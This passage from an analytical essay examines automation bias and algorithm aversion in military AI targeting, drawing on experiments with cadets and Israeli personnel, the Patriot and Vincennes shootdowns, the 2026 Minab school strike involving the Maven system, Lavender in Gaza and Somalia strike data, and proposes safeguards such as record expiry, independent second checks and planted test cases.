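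Correct labels did not significantly reduce these mistakes, and the cadets were usually confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. A correct flag might likewise fail to change the mind of a crew that looks at the port-town block and thinks it can see a barracks.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the largest of these military samples, with 2,015 Israeli personnel across two experiments. Shandler and his colleagues built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants whether they would approve strikes. Their University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was written before they had results and listed both greater deference to AI and greater reliance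 on people as possible outcomes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed this difference. The study found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeating, without testing it, the claim that people defer to targeting systems. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes the result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

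This evidence is important because so many participants came from an armed force and the screen imitated a real one. It undermines the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer proposes. But approval rates don't measure accuracy, and a lower rate alone doesn't show algorithm aversion. Participants who turned down more of the system's proposed strikes may have been refusing lawful targets or spotting weak evidence.

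The Israeli experiments, like the Dutch ones on civil servants, can't rule out over-reliance on both kinds of adviser. If people approved 90% of the bad strikes that an analyst proposed and 80% of those that the system proposed, the result would look like a preference for human advisers.

It is also unclear whether removing the gap is an improvement. According to the abstract, the explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluation, but in the civilian experiments, explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which happened here, researchers would need to include strikes with known faults and count how many participants approved them.

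This caution may not protect the school if it is missing from the records. Participants were most reluctant when the expected civilian harm was high, but without the school the estimate for the block will be low, and the commander will not have that reason to hesitate.

The number of strikes can rise even if commanders are more reluctant to approve each one. Shereshevsky compares human staff who identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If commanders approved 80% of the first group and only 60% of the second (both rates are invented), approved strikes would rise from 80 a year to 10,950. Shereshevsky himself is concerned that this capacity would remove a practical limit on lawful destruction, but he describes that argument as theoretical and warns against relying too much on a single study.

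### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | No | Answers before and after random advice | Usually gave way when the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | On the easier trials | Answers before and after advice from an AI or a person | Changed 23% of answers |
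| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | On the trials used to count errors | Cadets and public, before and after advice | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Yes, by watching the clip | Correct, incorrect and absent labels | No significant effect of labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Only from the information supplied | The system and human analysts | Approved fewer strikes on the system's information |

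Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether people could check the advice. They mostly deferred to it when they had only a fading memory to go on, but mostly ignored the labels when they could watch the person and the weapon. A commander's situation is usually closer to the first. The commander can check the photograph of the block, but small goalposts are much less obvious than a rifle, and many files won't contain anything that clear.

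Skill probably matters for the same reason. The cadets could recognise the aircraft, so they needed less help than the public, who were close to guessing. But rank or general military experience does not necessarily bring that kind of skill. An officer who has never studied images of schools is in much the same position as an untrained person looking at wing tips.

The Australian cadets stopped trusting the aid's labels after seeing incorrect ones on a scene they could view themselves. Holbrook's participants never found out that the robot was guessing. Targeting staff are usually in the same position, because they rarely learn about missed sites.

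The effect of time pressure is less clear, because none of these studies varied time alone. In the aircraft task, people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often on the harder trials, but those trials gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft. Some Australian cadets complained that their clips were too slow to create urgency, and they might have used the labels more if rushed.

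Another part of the difference may come from whether the system recommends a strike or warns against one. In the Israeli experiments, participants decided whether to approve a strike, so distrusting the system meant holding fire. If the same people distrusted a system that warned them of a school, they would be more likely to attack the school. A study could test this by giving the same officers strike proposals and protected-site warnings from one system and comparing how much they doubt each.

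In three of the studies, participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. In the civilian experiments, this step tended to make people agree less with an aid, whether the aid was right or wrong. On a real targeting screen, the label usually appears before the operator has made a judgement, so the aircraft experiments may underestimate how often a wrong label would mislead people. In the drone experiments, participants often deferred to the advice even though they had answered first.

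Finally, nobody in these simulations could be blamed for a death. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to share responsibility. If this is common, people could defer more when real lives are at stake. They could also be more careful, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

The studies suggest that people defer to an adviser when they can't judge for themselves and think it is competent, and ignore it when they think they can see the answer. They don't support a general claim that soldiers either obey or distrust targeting software. Both habits could lead to an attack on the school, because operators might defer to a system that has no record of it or ignore one that flags it correctly.

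### Noticing a site that the system has not flagged

None of these experiments measured omission errors in targeting. In each, the aid gave an answer or a proposal that participants could accept or reject. The Australian cadets saw clips without labels, but a missing label did not imply that software had searched the scene and found nothing. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice went to the next trial without a chance to revise their answer. Kahn and colleagues identify this as a limitation and call for designs that test omissions.

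These experiments don't cover protected sites either. The Australian team made its own Red Cross flag to experiment with military AI software, but it reports results only for people with weapons, cameras and phones. The closest evidence on an aid that gives no alert is still the prescribing experiment with medical students.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who do this work, such as imagery analysts, legal advisers and officers who approve strikes. Each would review 40 invented target files in a day. Each file would contain the nomination, a recent photograph, the military record with its date, and access to a civilian register that takes a minute to search. In one of the 40, the target labelled a barracks would actually be a school that is missing from the data the software uses. The photograph would show goalposts, and the register would list the school.

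The researchers would assign participants at random to one of three versions:

1. There is no automated check, and participants know that they must look for protected sites themselves.
2. The software flags the protected sites in its data and otherwise shows nothing.
3. The software does the same, but reports "no adequate search" when its record is old or it has searched too few sources.

The main measure would be the share of participants who approve the strike on the school. A log of what they opened would separate those who never looked at the photograph from those who looked and mistook the school for barracks. A prompt to open the photograph would help only the first group. The researchers would also have to count refusals of lawful targets, since a participant who refused everything would also refuse the strike on the school. A few other files should contain sites that the software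 flags correctly, so that participants see it working.

Participants must be able to find the clue. Before the experiment, the researchers could give the file to similar staff, tell them it may show a school, and count how many find the school. If only a third did, the experiment would mostly measure the quality of the photograph.

If each participant's files contain one hidden school, the number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% approved the strike without an automated check and 60% approved it with a check that gave no warning. About 97 people in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 50% approved it without the check, each group would need about 390. Hiding ten schools in each participant's files would reduce these numbers, but participants would soon start looking for schools, and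 the experiment would no longer resemble operators' actual work.

A second experiment could test teams. The same file would go from an analyst to a legal adviser and then to a commander, and the researchers would compare the team's decision with those of three people who each reviewed the file alone. If teams approved the strike on the school more often than all three lone reviewers missed the problem, the likely cause would be that each team member had left the checking to the others.

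## What happened in real operations

Experimenters know which of a decision aid's answers are wrong because they planted the errors, but after a real attack investigators have to work out what the software displayed, what each person knew and who could have found out more. Two older cases have unusually good official records. In both, a crew had only minutes to identify an aircraft on their screens, though neither case involved a protected site on a target list.

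### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between those dates a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar.

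The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry explained the first loss in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered types from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado fit them as it descended to land. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request for a code identifying it as friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's crew thought a missile was coming at them and fired, having had about a minute to decide.

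The board found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It said Patriot operated largely automatically, in a way designed for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew would then have had good reason to doubt a missile classification, even if the software was almost always correct in tests. The board recommended giving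 operators more involvement and control.

Firing at the Tornado was a commission error, because the crew followed a wrong classification. The crew less clearly showed automation bias, which requires that better information was available. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They could have waited, but they had been trained not to. The over-reliance came mostly from the training and the operating rules.

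### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner since shortly after take-off. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

Accounts differ on what Aegis showed. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer writes that the system displayed the aircraft as an F-14 and that the crew trusted the computer over other evidence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports a different reading, because the ship's data tapes recorded an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a code of the type airliners use. It was at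 about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the captain fired.

The F-14 label came from the crew. An operator reported a brief military transponder signal, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Fogarty's team thought the operator had left the equipment set to listen there after the airliner had flown on. Some of the crew then called out that the aircraft was descending. The investigators attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious effort to make data fit expectations. One officer warned that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

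In a later explanation, the Aegis system played a larger role. Aegis changed the airliner's track number partway through the flight, and some analysts think the captain asked about the old number after Aegis had reassigned it to another aircraft that really was descending.

If Fogarty's account is right, the crew would have done better to rely on the system more, so automation bias was not the main cause. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit well either, because nobody considered the system's data and rejected them. The display made the mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings and asked for better displays.

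### The school in Minab, 2026

The deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to AP (2026). Almost all public information about its causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the site gained a fence and three public entrances, and watchtowers were removed. The school also got a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2022 new walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings, so there was a second protected site beside the naval base.

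The school was a fixed site, so the United States could have examined it without time pressure. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance, and had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time. Human reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the last day or two before an attack.

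The attack came during morning lessons on the first day of the war. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile hit and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. It is not known whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles.

Journalists have since reported three main failures. Only the last looks like automation bias.

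### An analyst's note that never reached the target database

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the report as the Los Angeles Times carried it.

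The official database was still the MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, was years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one.

This failure resembles the one in Belgrade, where somebody had the right information but it did not reach the people who needed it. No automated aid misled anyone about the 2019 note, so this was not automation bias.

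The later reviews are harder to classify. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If the reviewers opened a new photograph and missed the school, they made an error of image analysis. If they only confirmed that the building was still listed as "military", they relied too much on a record, though one that people had typed in.

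According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Images from 2018 already showed coloured walls and a football pitch. If both details are correct, someone looking closely at the old imagery could have recognised the school, provided the imagery was sharp enough.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July, CNN reported that the database had contained warnings about old data. The most detailed summary is Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026). Both the MIDB and MARS marked certain records as needing an update before use. Targets needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list, and senior commanders approved some despite the warnings.

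Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes two sources who said the motive for the decision was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The same sources considered the decision a direct cause of the strike on the school.

Analysts had been trying to update the records for thousands of targets. According to Harici, they started with mobile targets that were likely to be attacked first and sites that threatened American forces. Fixed facilities came later, and the record for the compound beside the school was more than ten years old. This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which can move overnight, but it was a poor choice for protecting civilians, because a building's occupants can change and planners had years to check.

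Commanders who bypassed these warnings overrode correct advice, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. They were reportedly in a hurry, and nobody has reported that they distrusted the warnings, so this may not have been algorithm aversion, although it resembles it. Showing people how accurate the warnings are may persuade those who override them because they think they are wrong, but it would not help those who accept that a warning may be right and decide they have no time for it.

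The warnings also gave commanders less information than a school flag would have. They marked a record as old but didn't indicate what might have changed. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, most of them probably concerned sites still in military use, and any single warning would have seemed unimportant. There is no public count of how many targets carried one, which makes it harder to tell whether commanders ignored a rare and serious alarm or a notice that appeared almost everywhere.

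Another safeguard may have failed. American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

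Central Command had few civilian-harm specialists available to object. Harici reports that cuts had reduced this staff from ten people to one full-time employee. According to TribLive, the command's spokesman denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number. In the same article, a former Pentagon staff member recalled that the no-strike lists were well known to be out of date and that work on updating them stopped after Hegseth's cuts.

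### Staff who expected Maven to flag old data

Bloomberg published a further investigation in September, citing officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much.

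CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence it used. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

This is the closest the public evidence comes to showing automation bias. If these staff saw no flag and concluded that the record was current, they made an omission error, because better information was available. The school was visible in commercial images and had been online for years. Accepting Maven's recommendation to attack the site would have been a commission error. The two errors could easily occur together, since a recommendation without a flag looks like one that has passed a check.

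The officials' account does not prove that automation bias caused the strike. They described some of the staff at a large headquarters, and it is not public whether those staff handled this target. It is also unknown whether the staff would have checked the record themselves without Maven. Given the workload, they might have accepted a spreadsheet entry just as readily.

Users had some reason to expect Maven to flag old data, because Palantir's own brochure advertises features that show how old intelligence is. Central Command may not have had those features or may not have turned them on. A buyer could read the brochure and assume that the software checks dates, while the company assumes that the buyer does. Palantir's reply may be a fair statement of its responsibilities and still describe a dangerous gap, because somebody had to be responsible for checking dates.

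The July and September reports seem to conflict, since in one the system gave warnings and in the other staff relied on it to give them. But the reports may describe different people. Senior officers could have overridden the warnings in the database before the site reached Maven, and staff who used Maven afterwards could have seen a target with no warning attached. The published inquiry could confirm or refute this guess by giving when and where each warning appeared.

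### Whether people or AI were to blame

Early reports mostly blamed people. According to the Arms Control Association, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and described it as human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can take in far more information than human analysts and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

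Albergotti was right about what software could do with the right sources. But Maven reportedly recommended the site based on a record that listed it as military, which shows that a capable system can repeat an old mistake if nobody connects it to better sources. Albergotti also wrote in March, before the reports about bypassed warnings and misplaced confidence in Maven.

The September report led to the opposite exaggeration. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, attributed the strike to AI, but the article also listed outdated intelligence and staff cuts. EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he thought a person had made the final decision.

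Even when a person gives final approval, software can contribute to automation bias, which is itself a human error, by making a weak record look well tested. Just Security suggests that Maven, if it used the old classification without checking it, may have "laundered it into the strike package" with a false appearance of analytical confidence. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, put the responsibility on the command. According to The Decoder, he said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and he complained that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

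The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a more limited role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows what Claude contributed to the entry for the school.

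Speed is probably the most important link between Maven and the errors people made. The Arms Control Association cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Old records existed long before Maven, but a headquarters that can assemble a target list in minutes can act on far more of them before anyone rechecks them.

### The dead, the UN mission and the unpublished inquiry

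Counts of the dead differ.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 boys and girls |
| UN communication in July, citing information received | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials, cited by Reuters | More than 175 children and teachers |

The UN communication gives 168 as a total, though not a final one, while the Iranian communication gives it as the number of children, so somebody may have mislabelled it. By any of these figures, the strike would be among the worst American attacks on civilians in decades. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that a group of senators called it the largest such incident since 1991, when American forces bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

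The UN mission found that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. Just Security had earlier counted three. According to EconoTimes, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

Just Security doubted that prosecutors could prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because the crime requires intent and nobody involved seemed to know that the building was a school. It saw a stronger case for a breach of the duty to verify targets, and for charging individual service members with dereliction of duty under American military law. That analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned the commanders. CNN's July report weakens that assumption but does not overturn it,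 because a warning that a record is old is not a warning that the building is a school. The report does make it harder to argue that the staff took every feasible precaution.

As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry or announced a release date. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and reportedly submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held. A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Donald Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American, and in July he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials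 planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

The military also skipped a routine review. It normally assesses a strike in three stages. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said in July that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. A US official replied that the outside investigation replaced it, but one source said the military could have done both at once.

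The delay has practical as well as political consequences. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see the interview findings, although commanders were still attacking targets in Iran and could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. People can't match their reliance on a system to its accuracy if they never learn how it failed. By comparison, the Pentagon released a redacted version of Fogarty's report on the Vincennes less than two months after the ship shot down the airliner.

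### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of over-reliance on military AI concerns people rather than buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely Gaza's residents were to belong to an armed group and at one point had marked up to 37,000 of them. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Many of the strikes hit family homes.

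The officers also said that the army had checked a sample and found about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate applied to all 37,000, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking whether each target was a man would have exposed very few of those errors, since most men in Gaza were not fighters. At 20 seconds per target, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours.

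The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and stated that analysts must examine each target independently. The article in the legal magazine JUSTICE likewise disputes that machines made the decisions. In the Israeli experiments on approving strikes, participants were also more cautious towards an AI system than towards human analysts, but the experiments took place outside combat, and a unit under pressure to produce targets may behave differently.

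Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected. If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias is only part of the problem. They said the army had authorised them to rely on Lavender after testing the sample, so their superiors had decided to accept a known error rate, and a reviewer who spent an hour on a file would have been working against the policy.

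### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases can't show whether a system makes civilian harm more or less common overall. Shabibi (2026) tried to find out in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived. Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

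| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, partly because there were more than twice as many strikes. Deaths per strike also rose, by about a third. These figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that Maven increased it.

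The main reason is that the rules changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Any comparison that includes earlier strikes therefore reflects the change in rules as well as the new software. The Intercept (2019) also reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump. More attacks under looser rules could have raised both the total and the rate even without Maven.

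The counts are uncertain too. An Amnesty International investigation attributed 14 deaths to five airstrikes, but US Africa Command rejected its findings. Experts told The Intercept that looser standards may also have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. Airwars' figures are minimums, and the totals are so small that one or two deadly strikes could change the rate considerably.

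The figures also don't separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms supported in Iraq and Syria is still classified. To make a convincing comparison for Somalia, researchers would need to know whether each strike used Maven, and to compare strikes made under the same rules, against similar targets and in similar places.

Shabibi describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the men were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

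If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and somebody wrongly judged it to be a threat. A test that counts correct detections would count the detection as a success. It is unclear whether the commander relied on Maven for that judgement or made it independently, so the case shows that an accurate detection can lead to civilian deaths, but not that automation bias caused them.

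## Procedures, training and rules meant to keep human checks real

By most accounts, a person approved the strike on the school in Minab, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it. An army can also regulate what the approver must look at, how much time they get and who reviews their work afterwards. Hospitals and airports have tried some of these measures, with mixed results.

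### A second check from different sources

A second reviewer is useful mainly when they can find something the first could not. For the port-town block, the second reviewer would receive the coordinates and a new photograph, but not the label "barracks", and would search the education register themselves.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double check but rarely independently, because one usually told the other what to expect. The study found no benefit from such double checks over a single check.

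Targeting staff could easily develop the same habit, because the second reviewer receives a file that already has a title and a colleague's signature. Software could hide both until the reviewer has written down what the building looks like.

The army also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. If a senior officer can simply pick one opinion, the officer may side with the reviewer who has a database entry over the one who saw goalposts. It is safer to put the target on hold until somebody gets new information.

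An independent search might take half an hour per target. A command without time to search for every target could reserve the search for buildings in towns and targets with old records, where an unrecorded school is most likely.

### An expiry date for each record

If target records expire at a set age, a target with an expired record can't go on a strike list until an analyst verifies it again. This rule works even if nobody suspects that a particular building's record is wrong.

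If 2% of buildings changed their use each year, about 15% of records would be wrong after eight years without review, compared with 2% after one year. A command with 10,000 records that spent half an hour reviewing each one would need 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts, to review them all annually. Reviewing them every two years would halve the work, but about 4% of records would be wrong by the time they were reviewed.

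These reviews are manageable in peacetime, but not if they pile up until a war starts. In the Minab case, the databases reportedly marked old records as needing an update, and senior officers approved some of those targets anyway. An expiry date is no stronger than a warning if an officer can waive it for hundreds of targets at once.

Staff can also renew a date without looking at the site again. They reportedly revalidated the Minab compound several times. A renewal should therefore require evidence newer than the last review, such as an image, and record the name of the analyst who examined it.

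Checking every record at the same interval would waste effort, because an isolated bunker is unlikely to become a school, while a spare building on the edge of a base might.

### A written reason for overriding a flag

A rule can require anyone who proceeds despite a flag to record why. Recording the reason slows the decision a little and leaves evidence for investigators. In the Minab case, CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the motive for bypassing the warnings, and an officer who had to record that reason might have hesitated.

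There is little evidence for this effect. In the experiment on choosing job applicants, stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase their checking. Writing a reason may work better because it takes more effort than reading a reminder, but that is a guess.

A rule that requires staff to give reasons usually fails when they can repeatedly choose "military necessity" from a drop-down menu. A useful reason contains a fact and its source, such as "image of 9 May shows sailors drilling in the yard". Somebody outside the approving command should read a sample of these reasons, because otherwise nobody will notice when they become a formality.

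The rule also has no effect when no flag appears. The commander who accepts a screen with no flags for the port-town block is not overriding anything, so the rule does not require an explanation. An army could extend the rule by requiring a written reason for relying on any record more than two years old.

### A limit on approvals per hour

Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI "within the cognitive capacities of users". A limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour would make that goal measurable.

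American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war against Iran. At ten minutes per approval, one day's list would take 57 hours, the work of seven or eight officers on eight-hour shifts. That is a modest number for a large headquarters, so a fast campaign doesn't by itself require anyone to approve targets in seconds. Ten minutes is enough to open a photograph and read the dates on a record, but a new satellite image would have to be obtained before the approval stage.

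In experiments on time pressure, people with less time stayed closer to an aid's suggestion, which supports giving people more time to decide. But none of the experiments on using force varied time alone, so they don't show what the time limit should be.

A limit on approvals is also easy to evade. An officer can approve a target in 20 seconds and wait out the rest of the ten minutes. A command can list 40 buildings as one target, or let inexperienced officers approve targets. The limit would also need an exception for troops under fire, which commanders might apply too broadly. It is probably more useful as a trigger for review. A supervisor who sees a run of 20-second approvals in the log should find out why.

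### Training with the system's known errors

Telling people that software makes mistakes has a limited effect. In the trial of language model advice, faulty answers misled physicians even though all of them had training in AI.

Letting operators experience an aid's mistakes during training seems to work better than only warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students received wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that these could occur. Those who had experienced the failures checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

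A trainer could give targeting staff a file like the one for the port-town block, let them approve the attack, and then show them the goalposts. Most of the training time should go to misses, because staff will seldom discover them in real operations. Trainers should also include correct flags. The labels shown to the Australian cadets were wrong half the time, and many cadets stopped trusting any of them. An officer who learned the same distrust in training might dismiss a correct warning about a school.

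Reviewers benefit from learning where a system fails as well as how often. If they know that a check finds most schools but few that opened recently, they can better decide which photographs to open. The training has to be updated when the software changes.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage over-reliance, because they control their users' training, doctrine and procedures. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but that comparison can't show whether training was the reason.

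### Planted test cases

Trainers can test whether these measures work by planting errors in an exercise. They might delete a real school from the exercise copy of the database, propose the building as a target labelled as a barracks, and count how many reviewers notice. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and then show screeners whether they caught them.

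Suppose that reviewers catch all 60 schools planted in an exercise. Their true miss rate may still be above zero. If they miss each planted school with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in 60 cases is (1 − p)^60. The highest miss rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

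In an exercise with 60 hidden schools, a unit that misses about 5% of them on average would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same miss rate (3/60 = 5%), and this shortcut also works well for larger samples.

| Planted cases, all caught | Highest true miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
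| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss in 60 cases would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

These are shares of hidden schools, not of all targets. If the files for a campaign contained 40 hidden schools, a unit with a 5% miss rate would on average approve attacks on two of them.

An overall score can also hide a weakness. If 50 of the 60 cases were hospitals with a red cross on the roof and ten were schools in former barracks, a perfect score would still be consistent with a 26% miss rate for the schools. If three officers each reviewed 20 of the cases, a perfect score would be consistent with a 14% miss rate for any one of them.

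Planted cases should be rare, because people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. An exercise in which half the files contain a school for reviewers to find would therefore make reviewers look better than they are.

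A good test therefore takes a lot of time. With one planted school per 100 files, 60 cases require 6,000 files, which take 1,000 hours to review at ten minutes each. An army could spread the work over many units, but the result would then describe only the average unit.

Planting fake nominations in live operations, as airports do with fake weapons, would provide more data without extra exercises. It would also be reckless, because the army might bomb the nominated building if the software failed to remove the fake nomination in time.

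### Reviewing the logs after strikes

A log can record which sources the software searched, what it displayed, whether the reviewer opened the photograph and how long they spent on the file. Without this information, investigators can't tell whether a commander relied on a display that showed no protected site or studied a blurred photograph and misread it.

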